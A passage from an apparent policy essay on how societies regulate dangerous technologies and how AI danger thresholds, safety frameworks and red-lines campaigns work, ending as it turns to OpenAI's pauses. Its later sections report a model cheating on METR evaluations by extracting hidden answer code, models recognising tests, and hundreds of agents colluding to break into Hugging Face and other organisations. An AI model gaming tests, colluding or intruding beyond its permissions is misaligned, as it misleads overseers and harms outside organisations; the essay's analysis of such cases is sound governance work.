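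### Heritable gene editing and riskier viruses

After 2012, a tool called CRISPR made it much easier to edit genes, including those of human embryos, where changes would pass to later generations. In 2015 scientists called for a halt to making babies from edited embryos, and an international summit that December declared the practice irresponsible for the time being. *Trust in Science* compares this response with the earlier one to recombinant DNA, when private discussions also led to a published appeal and then a conference.

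In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in China, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Chinese guidelines already forbade this but set no serious penalty. Other scientists condemned him, a court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019, and China made the practice a specific crime in March 2021.

Both sides can cite the case of the gene-edited babies. Almost every scientist able to edit a baby chose not to, and the one who did, He Jiankui, went to prison. But one scientist was enough to do it, and nobody stopped him beforehand. A few edited children can't spread their changes through humanity in a year. If he had released a dangerous open-weight model instead, punishing him afterwards would have achieved much less, because copies could already have spread.

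Gain-of-function research includes experiments that make viruses more infectious or more deadly. In late 2011, the public learned that two laboratories had altered bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers paused such work for a year. In October 2014, after safety failures at US government laboratories, the United States stopped new funding for certain experiments on flu and two related groups of dangerous viruses. It resumed funding in December 2017 under a new review system.

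COVID-19 killed millions of people, and some scientists suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory. In May 2024 the US government published broader rules for risky research, due to take effect a year later. Before that date, in May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and write a stricter policy. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that as of August 2025 the research was "largely unfettered" around the world, with little coordination between countries. As of 2026, no treaty bans this research.

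Yudkowsky and Soares use this as evidence that people fail to act on warnings, and the five years between the pandemic and the funding halt support their view. But American policy did eventually become stricter, even without proof that a laboratory was responsible. The main obstacle was disagreement over the virus's origin, which became a partisan dispute. The same event persuaded some people that the research was intolerable and others that its critics were conspiracy theorists.

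### How long the responses took

The table shows the time from the first prominent public warning to the main binding rule. Narrower rules sometimes came earlier. Several American cities and states banned leaded petrol in the 1920s, the 1925 treaty banned the use of biological weapons in war, a 1963 treaty banned all but underground nuclear tests, and the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. "Agreement" means that the people who could act accepted that something had to change.

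| Case | Warning | Agreement | Main binding rule | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide (US) | November 1961 | August 1962 | October 1962 | 11 months |
| Recombinant DNA (US) | Summer 1973 | February 1975 | July 1976 | 3 years |
| Gain-of-function research (US) | Late 2011 | Still disputed | October 2014, funding only | 3 years |
| Heritable gene editing (China) | March 2015 | December 2015 | March 2021 | 6 years |
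| CFCs | June 1974 | March 1985 | January 1989 | 14½ years |
| Nuclear weapons | August 1945 | January 1946, on the danger only | March 1970 | 24½ years |
| Leaded petrol (US) | October 1924 | Early 1970s | December 1973 | 49 years |
| Biological weapons | June 1925 | April 1972 | March 1975 | 50 years |

These dates involve judgement. A defender of the late-response claim could fairly measure the delay from when the danger became clear, not from when someone first raised it. For CFCs, that means starting in 1985, which cuts the delay to less than four years. The delay for nuclear weapons would not change, because the danger was clear on the first day.

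Governments acted fastest where an agency already controlled what they wanted to restrict, as the FDA controlled drug approvals and the NIH controlled research grants. These were not the worst dangers. Governments were slowest where an industry depended on the product or a rival might gain a military advantage. Frontier AI has both problems, and most countries have no equivalent of the FDA for it.

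The technique biologists were using in 1973 had changed little by the time the NIH guidelines arrived in 1976, but AI companies may release several generations of models in three years. Even an AI rule issued as quickly as the NIH's could be out of date on the day it took effect, unless regulators could update it as quickly as companies change their models.

### What disasters do to legislation

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible disaster that pushes an issue up the political agenda. Thomas Birkland, who has studied these events since the 1990s, compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster*. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), he finds that most such events change which issues dominate the debate. But interest groups also respond, and some try to limit the attention the issue gets.

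Two accidents show how much the political response to a disaster depends on what people can see. When the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, television viewers saw dying birds on a wild coast, and Congress passed an oil spill law the next year after 14 years of deadlock. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 caused no visible damage, and the nuclear industry told Congress that the accident was a success because the back-up safety systems had worked.

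AI companies could make the same argument whenever they catch a model misbehaving, and it would sometimes be true.

*Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, a conference paper (Birkland, 2019), retracts much of Birkland's earlier view that a disaster makes a problem clearer. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 got weapons past airport security and forced their way through flimsy cockpit doors. Congress dealt with both problems, but it also passed the Patriot Act, a collection of police and surveillance powers that many conservatives had wanted for years. The official commission began work more than a year after the attacks and reported after the main laws had passed.

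After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, people blamed guns, video games, parents and underfunded schools. Congress mainly passed harsher penalties and more money for school security, which were the easiest measures to pass. Birkland concludes that a disaster doesn't guarantee change, but gives people who already have a solution a short time to attach it to the problem. Kefauver's drug bill fits this account better than it fits the idea that a society sees a danger and works out what to do.

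The same research partly supports the optimists. A second disaster soon after the first can convince people that they are seeing a trend rather than bad luck, and a shock can speed up a change that has already begun. But a more recent abstract, *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, argues that misinformation and political division have made focusing events less effective, with COVID-19 as its main example.

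The best measurements of how disasters affect legislation come from mass shootings, because the United States has had many and their timing is close to random. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) compares states that had just had a mass shooting with those that had not, using 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws from all fifty states between 1990 and 2014.

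Legislators respond to shocking events far out of proportion to the number of deaths. A mass shooting increased the number of gun bills introduced in the state where it happened by 15% the next year, or about 2.4 bills. Mass shootings caused only 0.13% of gun deaths, but Luca and his colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each death in a mass shooting led to as many bills as 125 ordinary gun murders.

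A mass shooting roughly doubled the number of laws passed to loosen gun restrictions where Republicans controlled the legislature, but had no clear effect on that number where Democrats did. Across all legislatures, mass shootings had no clear effect on the number of laws passed to tighten restrictions, although that number did increase after shootings that killed ten or more people. That increase is based on only 11 cases, and the analysis of tightening and loosening covers just 37% of the laws, because the people classifying the rest disagreed or found no clear direction.

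A politician who thinks that the best defence against dangerous AI is better AI could respond to an AI disaster by speeding up development, just as a legislator who thinks that armed citizens prevent shootings will respond to a shooting by arming more citizens. The United States reacted similarly after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. The launch alarmed the public, and the government set out to win the race with the Soviet Union. Congress passed a major education act within a year, and the budget of the main US science agency had tripled by 1959.

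Gun politics is an extreme case, since both parties had fixed positions long before each shooting. Opinion on AI may be less settled. Voters can also punish politicians for failing to act. *Sticking to One's Guns* (Yousaf, 2021) found that mass shootings reduced the Republican vote share by 1.7 percentage points in the counties where they happened. But even if a new law passes, it may not be enforced everywhere. The UCLA Anderson Review notes that more than 400 cities and towns adopted resolutions against enforcing new gun restrictions.

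### When an industry regulates itself

AI developers' safety frameworks have a close precedent in the chemical industry. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and the public made little distinction between companies. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association created Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that all of its roughly 180 members had to adopt. Nash observes that trade associations impose such codes mainly in industries that people consider unsafe or untrustworthy.

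Responsible Care had ten principles and over 100 required practices, but it set no limits on pollution. Each company set its own targets and graded its own progress, and the association had not expelled any member for failing to comply. A member of its board described this as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They weighted each factory's reported emissions by toxicity and compared the total with what they would expect from a factory of that size in that line of business. They tracked the companies from 1990 to 1996.

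Companies with worse records were more likely to be members, and members improved no faster than non-members. In some analyses they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the slower improvement was no longer statistically significant, so they are cautious about saying membership made things worse but more confident that it didn't help.

Toxic emissions across the chemical industry fell by nearly half over the period. But members improved at about the same rate as before the programme, while non-members sped up. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. They also raise the possibility that members reported their emissions more honestly and so looked dirtier at the start.

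A weak programme can do harm by making careless companies harder to recognise. After an accident, any member of Responsible Care could cite its membership as evidence that it took safety seriously. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes the underlying problems: poor performers join to improve their image, members promise more than they do, and companies benefit from the industry's reputation whether or not they helped to earn it.

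AI safety frameworks closely resemble the chemical industry's self-regulation. Companies again set their own danger thresholds, and when sixteen of them make a promise together, it is harder to tell which ones mean it. The main difference is that chemical companies mostly feared for their reputation, which they could protect without reducing their pollution. AI developers may fear catastrophe itself, and those that do gain nothing by only appearing careful.

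Self-regulation has worked better where someone could punish the worst performers. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up their own inspectorate. King and Lenox report that it twice gave its assessments to the government regulator, which once ordered a plant to shut down. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, effective programmes tend to have outside pressure, independent checks and a way to revise the rules. Responsible Care changed after the criticism. In 2002, 13 years after the programme began, the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* quoted the industry's reply that it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification.

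### Which technologies leave a record

These eight cases are not a sound basis for estimating a success rate. People remember thalidomide and Sverdlovsk because they make good stories, and a different eight could easily look more or less hopeful.

Such a list leaves out cases of quiet restraint. If researchers drop a dangerous idea early, historians may have nothing to notice. *List #1*, a collection of arguments that stopping advanced AI is hard but possible, quotes the researcher Matthijs Maas, who thinks people underestimate how often this happens.

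The opposite bias is harder to correct, because a technology that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. Suppose the inhabitants of a thousand planets each discover a weapon with a 50% chance of destroying them. About 500 civilisations survive, and historians in each can truthfully write that their people have always managed such dangers. Their records would look the same if the chance had been 1%. Humanity's survival so far is therefore weak evidence that it is good at surviving. Near misses are better evidence of how great the danger was. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an officer on a Soviet submarine reportedly refused to agree to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships, which suggests that the danger was greater than the peaceful outcome implies.

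Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, made the best-known case for the hopeful reading of this history in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She argues that people wrongly treat the course of technology as inevitable. She lists valuable technologies whose progress or use seems much slower than it could be because of concerns about safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), new recreational drugs and human cloning.

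Some of this restraint meant giving up large potential benefits. Grace says the FDA banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also points out that countries have barely pursued human genetic enhancement, even though it could make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. This counts against the view that countries always take an advantage when they can.

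The usual objection is that none of these technologies offered an advantage comparable to that of advanced AI. A country that rejects fracking pays more for gas, but a country that falls behind in AI might lose a war. Cloning would take a generation to produce any benefit, and most people find it repellent. Nuclear weapons did offer a comparable advantage, and the leading powers showed the least restraint with them. Biological weapons are only a partial exception, because when the United States gave them up in 1969, it already had thousands of nuclear warheads and little military need for biological weapons.

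Grace answers that the prize may not exist. If a superintelligence would probably destroy the people who built it, it is worth less than nothing to them and they have no reason to build one. She accepts that they might be mistaken about this, or might care more about a chance of scientific success than about harm in the distant future.

Historical evidence can't settle which comparison is right, because that depends on whether leaders believe they could control a superintelligence. As long as they do, they will see it as something like the atomic bomb in 1945 and want to have it first. If they became convinced that nobody could control it, they would see it as more like an anthrax leak, which no government wants. Even that might not stop them from building it, since Soviet leaders kept making anthrax after a leak killed people in one of their own cities.

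## Deciding when AI has become clearly dangerous

The danger of an AI model is harder to judge than the danger of anthrax, because the skill that lets a model repair a computer program also lets it attack one, and nobody can work out everything a model can do by looking at its weights. Governments and developers have therefore tried to define a model's danger by the computing power used to train it, by what it can do in tests, or by the probability that it will cause a disaster.

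### Training compute

The European Union's AI Act relies on training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in California's law. Crossing the threshold doesn't make the model illegal, but the developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

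*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, explains why training compute is an appealing measure. A developer can estimate it before building the model, and a regulator could check the figure with the company that supplied the computers. More compute has generally meant a more capable model, and only rich companies can afford much of it. Erben and colleagues call it the best measure available before release, but they would use it only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer inspection.

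The EU's threshold will soon cover far more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the threshold of 10^25 training operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, concludes that regulators will have to supervise many models or keep raising the threshold.

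The compute used to train a model has also become a poorer guide to its danger. Developers now improve models by letting them compute for longer when they answer a question, or by training them on material that other models wrote. Better methods also produce the same ability with less compute. As a hypothetical example, suppose a dangerous ability takes 8 × 10^25 operations today and the requirement halves every year. In three years a model at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations could have that ability, and in four years a model with half as much compute could.

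The Commission can also classify a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. But somebody must first notice that the model is dangerous, and the threshold was meant to avoid that wait.

The AI Act doesn't fix a level of danger either. It targets models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and the Commission must update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A model could therefore drop out of the category because its rivals had improved, without becoming any safer.

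Outsiders often can't tell which models are above the threshold. When Epoch AI tried to count them, some developers had published too little for a direct estimate, so it looked for models that scored at least as well as weaker models already known to be above 10^25. This is a sensible way to search, but it infers compute from ability, which is the reverse of the law's approach.

### Measured capability

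Developers' safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of danger. In biology, a model rates High if it gives a novice "meaningful" help in making a known biological or chemical threat. In AI research, a model rates Critical if it can improve itself without human researchers. These definitions are much closer to what people fear than a count of operations. But a developer can test a model only after building at least part of it, and somebody has to decide how much help is meaningful.

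Even a numerical test result can be disputed. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In this case, the time horizon was the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes 50% of the time. The model cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored the cheating.

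| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos when METR counted cheating as failure, as it normally does. Sol could do nearly seven weeks of full-time work if cheating was counted as success instead.

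Each method is defensible. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task, so counting the theft as a success exaggerates its ability as a programmer. But the ability to steal the answer would be very useful to a hacker, and counting the theft as a failure treats it as incompetence. If a law had banned the release of any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, releasing Sol would have been legal under METR's normal method and illegal under the other two.

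METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and was therefore below OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The judgement is reasonable, but OpenAI supplied the other scores, so an expert who distrusted OpenAI could reasonably have been less sure.

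Sol's bad behaviour also partly reassured METR, because the model misbehaved fairly openly and OpenAI caught it. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Bengio told a UN meeting that models can also recognise when someone is testing them (dpa-AFX, *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*), so a reassuring test result is weaker evidence than it looks.

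### Help with biological weapons

Anthropic has one threshold for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and a higher threshold for models that could help expert teams make new and far more destructive weapons. In its 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, Anthropic places its most capable models between the two thresholds.

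In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet judged that the model had not crossed the higher threshold. Both statements can be true, since a model might speed up an expert team's work without making a new kind of weapon possible. But a government that read only one of them might think the danger was already clear or that it could wait to act, depending on which one it read.

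The best experiment on novices is more reassuring. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt a series of tasks similar to those needed to make a virus. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. About 5% of the group with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the group without it, so AI gave no significant benefit on the trial's main measure. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences could have been due to chance.

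So few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a large effect. About five people in the group without AI completed the core tasks. Even if ten had done so in the group with AI, the difference could easily have been due to chance. The trial is good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it can't show how much those models would help a trained biologist.

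The trial also can't show what newer models can do. Hong and colleagues ran it in the summer of 2025 and published the results in February 2026, after developers had released more capable models. Anthropic's judgements about its 2026 models therefore don't contradict the trial's results. A government that insists on this kind of evidence will usually get it only after developers have released a newer model.

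### Estimated probability of harm

Some regulators limit the probability of a disaster directly. The US nuclear regulator, for example, aims to keep the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests that a similar limit for AI could forbid a model from adding more than a set number of percentage points to the probability that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

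A limit on risk applies to the harm itself, so a powerful model with excellent safeguards could pass while a weaker one that anybody could misuse would fail. But the probability of harm is hard to estimate, so Koessler and colleagues advise developers to use limits on risk to choose their capability thresholds, and then to base most decisions on those thresholds.

A record without disasters is weak evidence of safety unless it is very long. If *n* independent trials pass without a disaster, the 95% upper limit on the chance of disaster per trial is about 3/*n*. To show from experience alone that a model's annual risk is below 1 in 10,000, its developer would need about 30,000 years of safe operation, or 30,000 similar models that each ran safely for a year. Nuclear engineers can estimate risk without such a long record by combining the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves. AI developers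 have no comparable list of parts with known failure rates.

The law professor Matthew Tokson thinks people can still make useful estimates of the risk that AI causes human extinction. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), he suggests multiplying three probabilities: that someone builds an extremely capable AI system, that the system doesn't share human goals, and that it then causes human extinction. He thinks each step has useful precedents, such as the many species that humans have driven to extinction.

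The precedents leave a lot of room for disagreement. Someone who puts each of the three chances at 50% gets a 12.5% risk of extinction, while someone who puts each at 10% gets 0.1%. Neither set of estimates is absurd, yet the first result is 125 times the second. A legal limit of 1% would ban the technology under the first result but not the second.

### Whether to wait for better evidence

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, and that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson replies that this standard would rule out much of existing law, because governments already act on dangers such as pandemics and climate change without knowing the exact odds.

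Tokson recommends a "maximin" strategy, which means choosing the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If the worst result of regulation is slower progress and the worst result of doing nothing is extinction, the government should regulate. But someone who fears that regulation would let a hostile country build superintelligence first, or delay AI that could help stop a pandemic, could use the same strategy to argue against regulation. Tokson partly avoids this problem by applying maximin only where the risk of catastrophe is more than trivial, so people still have to estimate the risk.

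How sure a government should be depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that AI is dangerous, *F* the cost of an unnecessary rule and *M* the cost of failing to prevent a real danger. If the rule would work and the government has to decide now, it should act when

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If missing a real danger is 99 times as bad as imposing an unnecessary rule, the government should act once the probability of danger is above 1%. A government that waits until it is 95% sure is acting as if an unnecessary rule were 19 times as bad as a missed danger. Few people would defend that ratio when the danger is extinction, but it may be sensible for a minor harm that a company can easily repair.

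The demand for evidence has already affected legislation. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety requirements on the largest AI models. Tokson called it a small step in the right direction, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it two weeks after Tokson's article appeared. Newsom agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe but wanted rules based on an empirical study of where AI was heading. He then asked experts for advice and signed the weaker SB 53 a year after the veto. People who want evidence first can fairly say that their approach produced a law, though their opponents can reply that it took a year and that the law contains no ban.

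*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high standard of proof favours delay. Harms that have already happened are easier to study than harms with no precedent, and AI companies control much of the information about their models. Tobacco companies exploited a similar situation for decades by insisting that the science was uncertain, and the history of leaded petrol also supports the paper's argument.

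Casper and colleagues still want policy to follow evidence, so they would begin with rules that produce it, such as requirements to register powerful models, report incidents and give outside researchers access. But these rules don't specify how a government should respond to the evidence. Two governments could read the same incident report and disagree about whether it justified a ban.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which Bengio chaired, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because AI changes quickly while good evidence about its risks arrives slowly. A government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. This is a version of the Collingridge dilemma, made harder because the evidence may be about outdated models.

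### Who makes the decision

The developer usually decides first whether its model has crossed a threshold. It knows the model best, but it also loses money if the model has crossed one. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show compliance with the AI Act, tries to manage this conflict inside the company. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), developers must decide who oversees serious risks, who owns them, who monitors them and who checks that the arrangement works. This makes it harder for everyone to assume that a colleague is dealing with the danger. But all these people still work for the developer or depend on it for information.

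An outside evaluator has less to gain from a favourable result, but it needs the developer's permission to see the model. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says both sides understood this as a check for confidential information, and that the review didn't change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

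In September 2026 Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that much of what Amodei wanted had become law in Europe a year earlier. Legal force matters if an evaluator finds something alarming, because a company that invites an evaluator in voluntarily can end the arrangement.

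A government could overrule a developer that called its own model safe. The European Commission, for example, has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). But officials would still need enough expertise to defend their reading of a disputed test, and they could face pressure from governments that want their own AI companies to succeed.

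### The Seoul promises and the red-lines campaign

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to state the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They were supposed to publish these thresholds before a summit in Paris the following February. Many did, and the *International AI Safety Report* counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. But each company chose its own thresholds, so one developer could consider a model too dangerous to release while another considered it acceptable.

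Governments did less to keep their own promise to work out shared thresholds. The declaration from the Paris summit in February 2025 contained none, and the United States and Britain didn't sign it. In November 2026, two and a half years after Seoul, President Macron of France brought governments and companies together again to sign the Paris Call for AI Security. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that they promised to establish a common framework for evaluating and managing risks, including misuse and loss of control. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties.

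The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urged governments to agree on strongly enforced international bans by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. Z.ai, the Chinese company formerly known as Zhipu, signed as an organisation.

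Some of the campaign's suggested red lines concern how people use AI. One would forbid governments from letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, a principle the United States and China had already accepted. Others concern what AI systems do, such as attacking critical infrastructure. The campaign deliberately left the exact definitions to scientists and diplomats, which made it easier for people with different fears to sign but postponed the hardest part. A rule about nuclear launches needs no test of how capable a model is, but a ban on releasing a dangerous hacking system would raise the same disputes as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

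The campaign continued after its launch with a meeting in London that December, where more than 140 leaders and experts discussed how to turn shared concern into joint action, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026). But about five weeks before the campaign's deadline, governments were still far from an agreement. At the end of a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked them to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* reports that he wanted the framework within a year, and that there was no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

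Talks on autonomous weapons, another of the campaign's examples, went little better. The UN had been discussing these weapons since 2013, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that governments agreed that same week to keep talking until 2028, without committing to binding rules. The forum works by consensus, so any country can block a deal. Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the text.

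Autonomous weapons may be an unfairly hard test because some armies want them. No government wants to lose control of its own AI, so a red line against loss of control could attract more support. But governments would still have to agree on which systems pose that risk. Renata Dwan, a specialist in international security, says in Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that rich and poor countries see the risks of AI very differently.

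### Whether thresholds move

Setting a threshold in advance is useful only if people keep to it when a model gets close. The EU's compute threshold has survived so far. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pressed the Commission to raise it, partly to help their own companies. Bengio also supported a revision, so not everyone who wanted a change was trying to weaken the law. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update in April 2026. The official text still gave 10^25 operations in late July.

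*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) identifies Biden's 2023 executive order as the first real example of a compute threshold. That threshold ended when Trump revoked the order.

Developers have changed their capability thresholds. In 2024 OpenAI rated its GPT-4o model borderline "medium" for persuasion and "low" for every other danger in its framework. In 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework and said it would address it through other policies. The red-lines campaign, by contrast, lists superhuman persuasion of large populations among the things governments might prohibit.

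Anthropic also changed its higher threshold for biological weapons. Until February 2026, it covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, and speeding up existing work could be enough. It now concerns novel weapons with the potential for far greater damage. A model that can "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" seems closer to the old threshold than to the new one, though Anthropic may have had good reasons for concentrating on the worst disasters.

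Developers don't always move a threshold to avoid crossing it. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both applied stricter safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models had crossed a biological threshold, which is more cautious than waiting for proof. In September 2026 OpenAI declared GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyberattacks, but still released it with restrictions.

People learn more about AI every year, so some thresholds ought to change. But it is hard to tell a correction from an excuse when the same company sets the threshold, measures the model and sells it. A developer could make this easier by announcing changes before it tests the next model, and by reporting for a time whether its models cross the old threshold as well as the new one.

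## What AI companies did when their own limits were reached

When AI companies wrote their first safety frameworks, no model was close to the upper danger thresholds, so they gave up little by making these promises. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind what the models could do. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, under which it would not release a model that still rated High after safeguards were added, and would stop developing one that still rated Critical. Google DeepMind published a framework in May 2024.

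In 2026 a model reached OpenAI's Critical level for the first time, and AI agents broke into the systems of real organisations. The companies' responses are the best evidence so far about whether developers hold back as the danger becomes clearer.

### Promises with exceptions

The promises had exceptions from the start. Anthropic said in its 2023 policy that it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent. A later version lowered the bar, so that Anthropic might relax its safeguards if any rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that its own models would then add little to the total risk.

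OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, under which the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to check first that the danger had really changed and to announce the adjustment. In its February 2025 framework revision, Google DeepMind said that its use of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

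Each exception makes sense for a single company, because keeping its model off the market achieves less if a rival's model already helps terrorists. But when several companies have such exceptions, the least careful developer can lower the standard for all of them.

Anthropic went further in the version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, dropping its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Instead, it promised to publish plans for improving safety and regular reports on the risks of its models. It reasoned that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and those who stopped will no longer be able to study the most advanced models.

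Transformer's headline on the change was "The end of voluntary pauses". Anthropic's reasoning agrees with "Racing to the Precipice", in which a leader can be careful only when its lead is large. But Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so a promise to pause only with a significant lead may seldom apply.

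The companies' record on easier promises was mixed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on commitments they had made to the US government since July 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The scoring counted only what companies had made public, so a company with good but undisclosed security could also score zero. The scores are better evidence that outsiders couldn't check the promises than that the companies had broken them.

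### The incidents of 2026

The first known breaches of 2026 began in April, but the public did not learn of them until 30 July. That day, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests that people had set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. A June incident involving an online portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, also became public only in September.

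The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be working separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test they were taking would be scored.

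More cases emerged when OpenAI reviewed its agents' activity. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reports that some agents gained access to data at the US Department of Education over the summer but collected only public information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Meta and Google also disclosed breaches.

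These incidents are close to the warning shots optimists hope for, because they came from several developers, affected outsiders, and did little lasting damage. But the public learned about them late, about three months late in the case of the Medicare portal. OpenAI learned of its agents' most serious attack only after the victim announced it, so a developer isn't always the first to notice that its system has become dangerous.

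### OpenAI's pauses and the release of Astra

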